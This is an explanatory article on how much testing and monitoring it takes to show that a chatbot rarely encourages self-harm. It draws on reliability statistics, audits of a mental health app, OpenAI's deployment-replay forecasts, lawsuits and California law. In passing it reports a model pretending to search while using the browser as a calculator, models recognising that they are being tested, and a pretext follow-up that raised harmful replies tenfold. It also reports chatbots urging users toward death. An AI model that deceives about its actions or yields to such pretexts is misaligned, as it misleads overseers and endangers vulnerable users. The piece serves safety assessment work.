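The calculation for conversations starts from the uniform prior. After *n* clean conversations, Bayes' theorem gives the failure rate *p* the probability density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next *m* conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so the overall chance is the average of that quantity over all values of *p*:

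∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵐ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, the result is just over one half, so a clean record of any length gives only about even odds of another clean run of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for running time. A system that has worked for *t*₀ hours has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of working for another *t* hours. Someone with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

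The invented service handles 100,000 at-risk conversations a week. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the chance that it goes a week without encouraging self-harm is 30,001/130,001, or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 1.9 million such tests. The company promises only that an average week will have at most ten failures. By the same reasoning, the chance of more than ten failures next week is about 6%.

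Few people hold the uniform prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about which prior best represents ignorance, but in their field the evidence falls short of the target by several orders of magnitude, and no such prior would make up the difference.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to deaths from self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

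Other questions take far longer to answer, while more common harms take much less time.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

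Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. Ten years later, Waymo has driven about as far as such a proof would require. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse.

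The 275 million miles would support a claim about deaths only if nobody had died, and Waymo's announcement doesn't give a separate rate for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. Injuries are common enough to compare, and Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

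An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted crashes of all kinds over roughly 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The reductions of 68%, 82% and 95% come from different distances and comparisons, but they show how much a safety claim can depend on what counts as a failure. A chatbot company could measure a common fault, such as never asking about suicidal thoughts, long before it could measure encouragement of self-harm. It would still have to show that the rates of the two faults fall together.

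### The record applies to one pattern of use

Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A low crash rate there doesn't establish a low rate on icy mountain roads. Reliability engineers make this limit explicit with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs. They then draw tests at random from the profile, so that each situation appears in testing about as often as it does in use.

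The profile also affects the choice of unit. Flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring failures per flight instead of per hour, since a long flight and a short one each have one landing. A chatbot's profile would need to cover the length of conversations, the user's age and language, and how openly users speak of suicide. Sampling real traffic reproduces that mix without anyone having to specify it, but only for current users. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and current reweighting methods fail when the test left out relevant users.

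Engineering standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software, accept a record of past operation as evidence, which they call "proven in use". Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that statistical methods for judging such records are also attracting attention for self-driving cars, because road testing plays a large part in arguments for their safety. The record counts only if the product is unchanged, people use it in much the same way as before, and someone noticed the failures.

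The top of the four safety levels in the standard IEC 61508 starts at 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. This is the same rate as the company's claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at this level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance was stricter in the early 1990s. Under it, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers said. The guidelines for certifying airliner software prescribed good working practices instead of a failure rate, because no available method could confirm such a rate.

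### Why an update spoils old evidence

A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini argue that high confidence in a repaired program therefore requires a long new run without failures, even if the program was reliable before.

Engineers can also use a reliability growth model, which projects how much rarer failures will become as programmers remove faults. But frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a smaller share of the risk. In one military system, total test time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. After enough repairs, another repair was as likely to make such a system worse as better.

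Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model to six small programs and assumed that it would hold all the way to the aviation target. Under that assumption, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Retraining a chatbot can alter every number in the model, a much larger change than repairing a few lines of code. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, since the developer probably used similar data and methods, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give them.

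### Starting from partial confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with limited prior knowledge about the failure rate. Assessors seldom know enough to state a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

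Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, and let *p* be the higher limit that the company wants to claim. If the test finds no failures, it's easy to see which prior is the most pessimistic. It puts the whole probability θ exactly at the goal, because a chatbot there is less likely to pass than a safer one. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where the chatbot breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing anyway. After *n* clean conversations, the confidence that the claim holds is at least

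θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(*p* − ε)

The company claims 1 in 10,000. Suppose its engineers aimed for 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the chatbot meets the goal | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence above about 56% shortens the test to less than the usual 30,000, and lower confidence lengthens it. In the last row, the assessor already believes the conclusion, so the test adds nothing. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, 90% prior confidence cut the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% raised it to 476 million.

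The amount of testing needed also depends on the gap between the goal and the claim. If the engineers had aimed only for 1 in 20,000, an assessor with 50% prior confidence would need 58,900 clean conversations. With that goal, no amount of testing could support a limit below 1 in 20,000, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than the goal.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, stress that a single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose everyone agrees that no chatbot fails less than once in a million at-risk conversations. After one failure, the most pessimistic prior moves the 90% down to that rate, where a failure is least likely, and the company needs about 54,000 conversations instead of 8,300. The ordinary method would need 47,400 after one failure. Salako and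 Zhao also find that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run of tests without failure can eventually lower that confidence.

The same approach can predict future operation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands correctly. With 90% prior confidence that the hypothetical service meets the goal and 30,000 tests without a failure, their formula gives it at least a 35% chance of a week without failures. A chatbot that exactly met the goal would have a 37% chance.

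### What could justify 90% confidence in a neural network?

For ordinary software, an assessor can point to a simple design, a careful development process and proofs that the code does what its specification requires. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say that machine learning rules out most of these methods. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can read them as a design. A proof would also need a formal specification, and nobody has written one for "does not encourage self-harm".

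The company could appeal to its history. If a development method has met its goal on all *k* earlier products, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works again at

(*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2)

With no earlier products, the formula gives 50%, so the company needs 32,700 clean conversations and gains nothing over the rule of three. To reach 90%, it needs eight earlier models in a row that each showed a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean conversations per model. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because it assumes the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones. A company that has changed its training method since the last model can't easily justify that assumption.

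The chatbot's previous version is a more promising source of evidence. Suppose the company is 95% sure from earlier evidence that the old version met the goal of at most 1 failure in 100,000 conversations, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both are true is at least 85%, so the new version needs about 13,400 conversations without a failure.

The 90% figure also needs evidence. In all five of Nepal and colleagues' comparisons, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. That fault is different from encouraging self-harm, but it still makes "no worse" a poor default assumption. A company that keeps its old test results could count how often past updates raised the rate of any serious fault, and use that frequency instead of an opinion.

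Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about the parts of a system that don't learn. A self-driving car can have a separate safety system that stops it when something goes wrong. Because this system's task is simple and may not need machine learning, engineers can verify it with conventional methods. Most of the prior confidence would then come from the safety system.

### Two layers with the same blind spots

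Chatbot services can add a second layer too. A separate classifier reads each reply and blocks it if it seems to encourage self-harm. Suppose the model on its own fails in 1 of 100 at-risk conversations, and the classifier misses 1 of 100 failures. If the misses are independent of the failures, encouragement gets through in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the company meets its claim with two mediocre parts.

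The multiplication is wrong if the same conversations are hard for both layers. Suppose that in 1% of at-risk conversations, the user only hints at suicide and the encouragement takes the form of quiet agreement. Both layers do worse there and better elsewhere, so that each still has an error rate of 1 in 100 across the whole mix. For the classifier, this means that the tester measured it on planted failures, spread evenly over all kinds of conversation. The combined rate is the sum over both kinds of

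share of conversations × model's failure rate × classifier's miss rate

| Error rate of each layer in the hard 1% | Encouragement that gets through | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 5,500 | 18 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

In the third row, the classifier misses 1 in 100 of the planted failures but about 1 in 4 of those the model produces. The only link between the two layers is that the same conversations are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini give this explanation for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

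Experiments have confirmed that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In the best-known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Butler and Finelli recount.

A test can easily miss that failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two of them failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

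The company could measure the overlap by running the classifier on the model's failures in real conversations. To show that the classifier misses at most 1 in 100 of them, it would have to catch all of about 300 failures. At the model's failure rate, finding that many takes 30,000 at-risk conversations, the same number needed to test both layers together. The second layer may still make the service much safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove it.

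Engineers try to reduce shared blind spots by making the layers as different as possible. A language model trained on similar text, with labels from the same staff, is therefore a weak choice of classifier for checking a chatbot. A list of forbidden phrases is simple and easy to check, but it can't recognise a reply that quietly agrees with the user. A chatbot also has no obvious safe fallback equivalent to stopping a car. Cutting off a suicidal user mid-conversation may leave that person worse off, so the fallback reply needs testing too.

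### Releasing in stages

A company can also limit the harm while it collects evidence by giving the new version to a small share of users and widening the release only if the results are good. Suppose the 30,000 test conversations left out some kind of user, and the new version fails in 1 of 1,000 at-risk conversations, ten times the claimed rate. A full release would cause about 100 failures in the first week. A release to 3% of users would cause about three, with a 95% chance of at least one, which would give the company a reason to stop.

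Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that Peter Bishop and colleagues have formalised this for self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping". The method uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower bound on the chance that the next stage of operation will be trouble-free. Each trouble-free stage raises the bound and permits a larger next stage.

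By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version has about a 91% chance of getting through each week without a failure if that week adds at most a tenth as many conversations as it has already handled cleanly. After 30,000 clean tests, the first stage would cover 3,000 at-risk conversations, or 3% of traffic, and the version would reach all users after about 37 weeks. A company that tolerates a few failures can move faster, but one that replaces its model every few months would never finish at this pace. The early users must also resemble the later ones. If the first stage includes only adults who volunteered, it provides little evidence about teenagers.

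Staged release works only if the records are good enough to learn from. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but many logs show only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad prove that an assessor who assumes the worst about such a log can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, because the most pessimistic reading of the total number of failures may be less pessimistic than the most pessimistic reading of a breakdown by type.

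A chatbot log that records only "policy violation" could group encouragement of self-harm with harmless fiction or a reply that omits a crisis line. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, the full input, the monitor's decision and the type of each error, which would also suit a chatbot company. They also note that even with good logs, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary when the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a chatbot's reply, nobody can observe how the user would have responded, and researchers can only simulate the rest of the conversation.

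### Where chatbots differ from aircraft and cars

Chatbots, like other software, fail on particular combinations of input that may look unremarkable, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. A mechanical part, by contrast, fails under too much stress, so a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 20. Angell and colleagues showed that ordinary rewording changed a chatbot's chance of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Random sampling from real use is therefore as important for chatbots as for flight software.

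The chatbot company's position is harder than an aircraft maker's in three ways. First, it changes its product far more often, and some changes, such as a new system prompt, take minutes. A proven-in-use argument needs a record for the version now in service. The invented service builds up enough traffic for that record in about two days, so the limiting factor is how fast people and judges can examine the traffic. Updates are therefore less of an obstacle for a large service than for a small one, if the company grades a fresh sample after each change.

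Clinicians also disagree about whether borderline chatbot replies encourage self-harm, whereas investigators seldom disagree about whether a crash happened. The reliability formulas don't account for this disagreement, because they treat each reply's classification as correct.

Users also adapt to the chatbot, unlike the roads a car is tested on. A user who meets a refusal may reword the request until something works and then tell others how. The operational profile therefore depends partly on the chatbot. A warmer or more permissive version may draw longer conversations from lonelier people, so a profile taken from last year's traffic could be wrong for this year's model even if its users haven't changed.

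### Making a safety case

No single piece of evidence covers all this, so engineers in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries assemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of such arguments for autonomous systems that include machine learning, in work commissioned by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

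Their method combines a claim about the system, factual evidence that supports it, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. The top claim is usually too vague to test, so the author first makes it precise and then divides it into smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. Every division needs a justification, called a side claim, for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

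The method also requires the author to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a confirmed case of encouragement that breaks the limit. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the judge never saw the user's earlier messages. The author has to answer each defeater with further evidence or narrow the claim. Part of the invented company's case might look like this:

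| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The test contained no encouragement | 30,000 at-risk conversations with no confirmed failure | The judge misses quiet agreement |
| The test resembles real use | Random sampling from current traffic | The detector overlooks users who only hint |
| The tested version is the one in service | Records of every model and prompt change | An operator changed the system prompt later |
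| The classifier catches what the model lets through | A trial on failures from real conversations | Both layers share a blind spot |

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest trying to refute the claim in a written counter-case. A company writing its own case may otherwise stop looking for objections once the diagram seems complete.

Combining the doubts into one number remains a research problem, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect most authors to judge qualitatively whether each defeater still matters. Even rough arithmetic can help, though. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its test resembles real use. If it does, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If it doesn't, the rate might be 1 in 100. The expected rate is then

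0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed limit. Tripling the number of clean conversations might reduce 0.0001 in the first term to a third, but the total would still be about 1 in 7,500. The company would gain more by spending the same effort on finding out which users its sample had missed.

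## What can records of real use add?

Once a chatbot is in service, its developer can sample real conversations with people in distress instead of guessing how they would write, at least for users whose records the developer is allowed to read. The developer still has to find the at-risk conversations among all the others, and someone still has to judge the replies.

### 20,000 conversations with a mental health app

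Ash is a chatbot built for mental health support. In 2026, six researchers, four of them employees of Ash's maker, published an audit of 20,000 real conversations with it. They picked 10,000 at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

Ash has two layers of protection. The language model that talks to the user is supposed to offer a crisis line when one is needed. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources. The auditors ran a judge model four times on each conversation to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not flagged, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. A conversation failed if the user showed signs of risk and neither layer had offered crisis resources.

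The psychologists confirmed three failures, all about self-injury rather than suicide. The failure rate varies widely depending on the denominator.

| Out of | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All audited conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged conversations | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed at-risk conversations that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

Ordinary conversations dilute the first rate. The second depends on how readily the judge flags a conversation, and the third describes only what happened after one layer had failed. None of the three is the failure rate for at-risk conversations, because the 80 exclude the at-risk conversations that the classifier caught.

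Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided, to look for cases both had missed. They found signs of risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. If 1% of all the audited conversations were at risk, there were about 200 of them, and the three known failures would be 1.5% of those. But with only six cases in the sample, the true number at risk could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 430, which would put the failure rate between 0.7% and 4%.

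By the rule of three, 600 conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 0.5% over all use. That sounds reassuring until one remembers that only about 1% of the conversations were at risk. A failure rate of 0.5% over all use could mean that half of them failed. Working from the six at-risk conversations directly, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to bring it down to 1%, and about 3 million to reach the 1 in 10,000 that the invented company claims.

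The judge flagged all six at-risk conversations and passed 589 of the other 594. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%, so it might miss nearly half of at-risk conversations. Ash's own model had also recognised the risk in all six. The judge may do worse on the conversations that matter most, those that both layers mishandle, because they are probably harder for a judge to recognise too.

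The results also depended on how much the psychologists could read. In September, they read every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four runs and the classifier had missed. This gave them too many false alarms to keep up with, so in December they read only those flagged in at least three runs. If they had found fewer failures in December, it would have been unclear whether Ash had improved or they had looked at less.

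The audit counted missing crisis resources, not encouragement of self-harm. If the psychologists had checked about 200 at-risk conversations for encouragement and found none, the upper bound on its rate would have been about 1.5%.

The same researchers counted harmful replies only in a separate test. They sent ten fixed prompts about suicide and self-harm, 100 times each, to the model without the app's other safety layers. The model gave a harmful reply 4 times in 1,000. After a follow-up message claiming that the information was for a presentation, it did so 100 times in 1,000, a total that could have come from a single prompt failing every time.

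### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An audit describes the version that people have already used. OpenAI has also used records of real conversations to predict, before releasing a model, how it will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model checks that reply for 20 kinds of fault. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers run the same checks on its real traffic and compare the fault rates with those they predicted.

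The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. On April 20 they replaced them with forecasts from an improved version of the method. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results that the forecasts would be compared with. They later found two mistakes in their figures, and correcting each one made the method look worse. On the registered score, the final forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

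OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

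Self-harm, defined as unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide, was one of the 20 categories. The rates below are per 100,000 replies in all traffic. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was made before the researchers had seen the outcome.

| Model | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 1.1 times too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 times too low |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |

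The GPT-5.2 forecast would have been falsely reassuring. If the replay covered about 200,000 conversations, as the sample of real traffic did, the forecast was based on only two or three unsafe replies.

The same judge graded the replayed and real conversations, so a consistent error would shift both rates together, and a close match between them doesn't show that either is right. Wrongly flagging 1 acceptable reply in 27,000 would be enough to produce the whole GPT-5.4 rate. The rate also depends on which replies are counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If every unsafe reply had answered such a message, 3.7 in 100,000 replies would be about 7% of the replies to those messages. The two figures come from different periods and use different definitions, so the 7% is only an illustration.

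Williams and colleagues also report that the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), meaning cases in which the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, got 7 of the 13 right. None of the 13 involved self-harm, whose rate never changed that much. Three of the 12 correct predictions concerned extremism, the rarest category, for which the method forecast 1.3 per 100,000 each time, while the actual rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6.

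OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is the rate the invented company claims over all its traffic. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure. The company would do better to replay 30,000 at-risk conversations, as far as its detector can find them. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that future work replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the resulting bias.

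Even then, the result would cover only the next reply. If the old model was careful for 20 replies, the new model continues a careful conversation that it might never have produced itself. The test would miss any quiet agreement that the new model would have built up gradually, as well as the user's reaction to its reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies in early experiments, but that finding isn't specific to self-harm, where a slow build-up seems especially likely.

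The sample also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A person who is hiding suicidal thoughts may well prefer a temporary chat.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classed 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It classed at least 98.9% of conventional tests of coding, mathematics and deception as tests.

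Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Across all categories, which again included self-harm, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

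At the rate measured for GPT-5.4, 100,000 replies would contain about four cases of unsafe assistance with self-harm, too few to compare models. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also expected people who volunteer their chats to leave out the more sensitive ones. Public records can therefore reveal common faults in any company's model, but they contain few of the long, private conversations in which encouragement is most likely to develop.

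### Monitoring the service after release

After release, the company can sample users' conversations every week. It would normally examine many of those a detector flags and only a few of the rest.

Suppose the invented service's detector finds 90% of at-risk conversations and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Each week it flags about 190,000 conversations, of which 90,000 are at risk. It misses another 10,000 at-risk conversations, which are among the 99.8 million it doesn't flag. Suppose also that the company can examine 90,000 conversations a week, and that the chatbot fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 at-risk conversations, whether flagged or not.

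| Weekly sample | Failures found, on average | Upper limit on weekly failures if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 from all traffic | 1 every two years | 3,300 |
| 60,000 flagged and 30,000 others | 3 a week | 10,000 |

The split sample finds about 300 times as many failures for developers to repair, but it gives a higher upper limit on the total number of failures. If a sample covers a fraction *f* of a group and contains no failures, the upper limit for the group is about 3/*f*. The light sample covers only 0.03% of the unflagged conversations, so its limit is 10,000 failures. The detector missed the same number of at-risk conversations, so the sample can't rule out that all of them failed.

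If the company found no failures in a week of flagged conversations, that would be good evidence about those conversations, with a limit of about 9.5 failures. The evidence is weak only for the unflagged ones. If the light samples showed no failures for a whole year and the chatbot didn't change, the limit for unflagged conversations would fall to about 190 failures a week, still 19 times the total that the company claims. To lower that limit to ten, the company would have to examine 30 million unflagged conversations and find no failures.

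People could not read that many conversations. At ten minutes each, even the 90,000 in the weekly sample would take 15,000 hours, which is the work of about 375 full-time readers. With a judge that passes 99.9% of acceptable conversations, people would have about 90 false alarms to read each week, which would take 15 hours. At the same error rate, the judge would raise 30,000 false alarms in 30 million conversations, which would take 5,000 hours to read. That is probably an overestimate, because the judge is likely to make fewer errors on conversations about spreadsheets than on conversations about despair. The judge also misses some failures, which raises every limit in the table.

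The company can study the detector's misses by starting with users whose risk came to light later. If someone speaks openly of suicide on Friday, the company can read what that person wrote on Monday and check whether the detector flagged it. This method can't find misses among users who never speak openly, but it yields far more missed cases per hour of reading than a random sample does.

Monitoring also means checking the results repeatedly. If the company runs a fresh test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a chatbot that stays exactly at the claimed rate has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of error across all the checks combined. The betting method that Li and colleagues apply to unknown kinds of failure works here too.

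This time the company bets that the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, and the alarm goes off if its imaginary money grows from one unit to 20. The bet is designed for a rate of 3 in 10,000, so each failure triples the money and each at-risk conversation without a failure reduces it by 0.02%. The times in the table are approximate and assume that the company examines 30,000 at-risk conversations a week.

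| True failure rate | Failures per week in the sample | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | No alarm in at least 95% of cases |
| 2 in 10,000 | 6 | 5 weeks |
| 3 in 10,000 | 9 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Less than a day |

The bet has to restart with each new version of the chatbot, because after ten weeks at the claimed rate hardly any money would be left, and a later rise to 3 in 10,000 would take nearly two months to set off the alarm. But each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

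A bet in the other direction can show that the rate is below the limit. If the bet is designed for a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the money reaches 20 units after about 33,300 at-risk conversations in which the chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm. Being able to check the results at any time therefore requires about 3,300 more conversations than a single fixed-size test.

A rise in the recorded failure rate doesn't show whether the chatbot or its users changed. In OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation came from changes to system prompts and other adjustments, but users' conversations also change. A school holiday or a celebrity's death could bring in different users and raise the failure rate even if the chatbot stayed the same.

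### What incidents and lawsuits reveal

Some failures come to light only because a family finds the chat log. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's suit over the death of his 15-year-old son as one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week in October. These are allegations, and not all of them concern suicide.

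A single authentic log of a chatbot encouraging self-harm refutes the claim that it never does, just as a successful red-team attack would. It can also show testers a kind of failure they hadn't thought of. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers considering a chatbot bill, recounts the lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to a character on a companion app. When the boy first mentioned suicide, the character objected. In their last exchange, he spoke of coming home to it, and it urged him to. Neither mentioned death, so a grader that saw only those lines would probably have passed them.

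The same analysis describes a Belgian man whose chatbot had encouraged him to join it in paradise. In both cases, the encouragement was a promise of reunion, which a test built around requests for information would not elicit. Testers can now write scenarios about such promises and search old conversations for more examples.

Other suits concern harm that a count of responses encouraging self-harm would miss. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a woman with epilepsy who is not said to have wanted to die. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

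Companies can discover new kinds of failure without waiting for lawsuits. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) proposes having a reasoning model look for signs of trouble in users' responses. This should work well for faults that annoy people, but it may work badly for encouragement of self-harm, because a user in despair may welcome a reply that agrees with them.

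Publicly reported incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures becomes public. At the claimed rate, the invented service has about 520 failures a year. If 1 in 100 of them became public, there would be about five reports. There would also be about five if the chatbot failed ten times as often and only 1 in 1,000 failures became public. The number of reports also rises when a well-known case makes other families look through old conversations, or when lawyers advertise for clients, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

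The bias can go in either direction. Failures may go unreported because a user who survives never tells anyone or a family never gains access to the account. But a shocking log can make a rare failure seem common. A company can't answer a lawsuit by citing a low failure rate, since the plaintiff needs to prove only one case.

### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

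- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- their procedures for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- their procedures for prohibiting chatbot replies about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user

The law doesn't allow the report to contain anything else, so it includes neither the number of failures nor the number of at-risk conversations, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thinking, so they should have an estimate of the number of at-risk conversations, but they don't have to report it.

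The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. It goes up when more users are in distress, when the detector raises more false alarms and when the chatbot repeats itself. If every recommendation in the study by Nepal and colleagues counted as a referral, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have about ten times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 for the same scripted users. The invented service could report 5 million referrals in a year whether it encouraged self-harm 520 times or 520,000 times.

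A July 2025 draft would have required operators to report more. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thinking in users and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular independent third-party audits. Trade groups objected that the reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose models and do little to reduce risk. The enacted law requires neither the two counts nor the audits.

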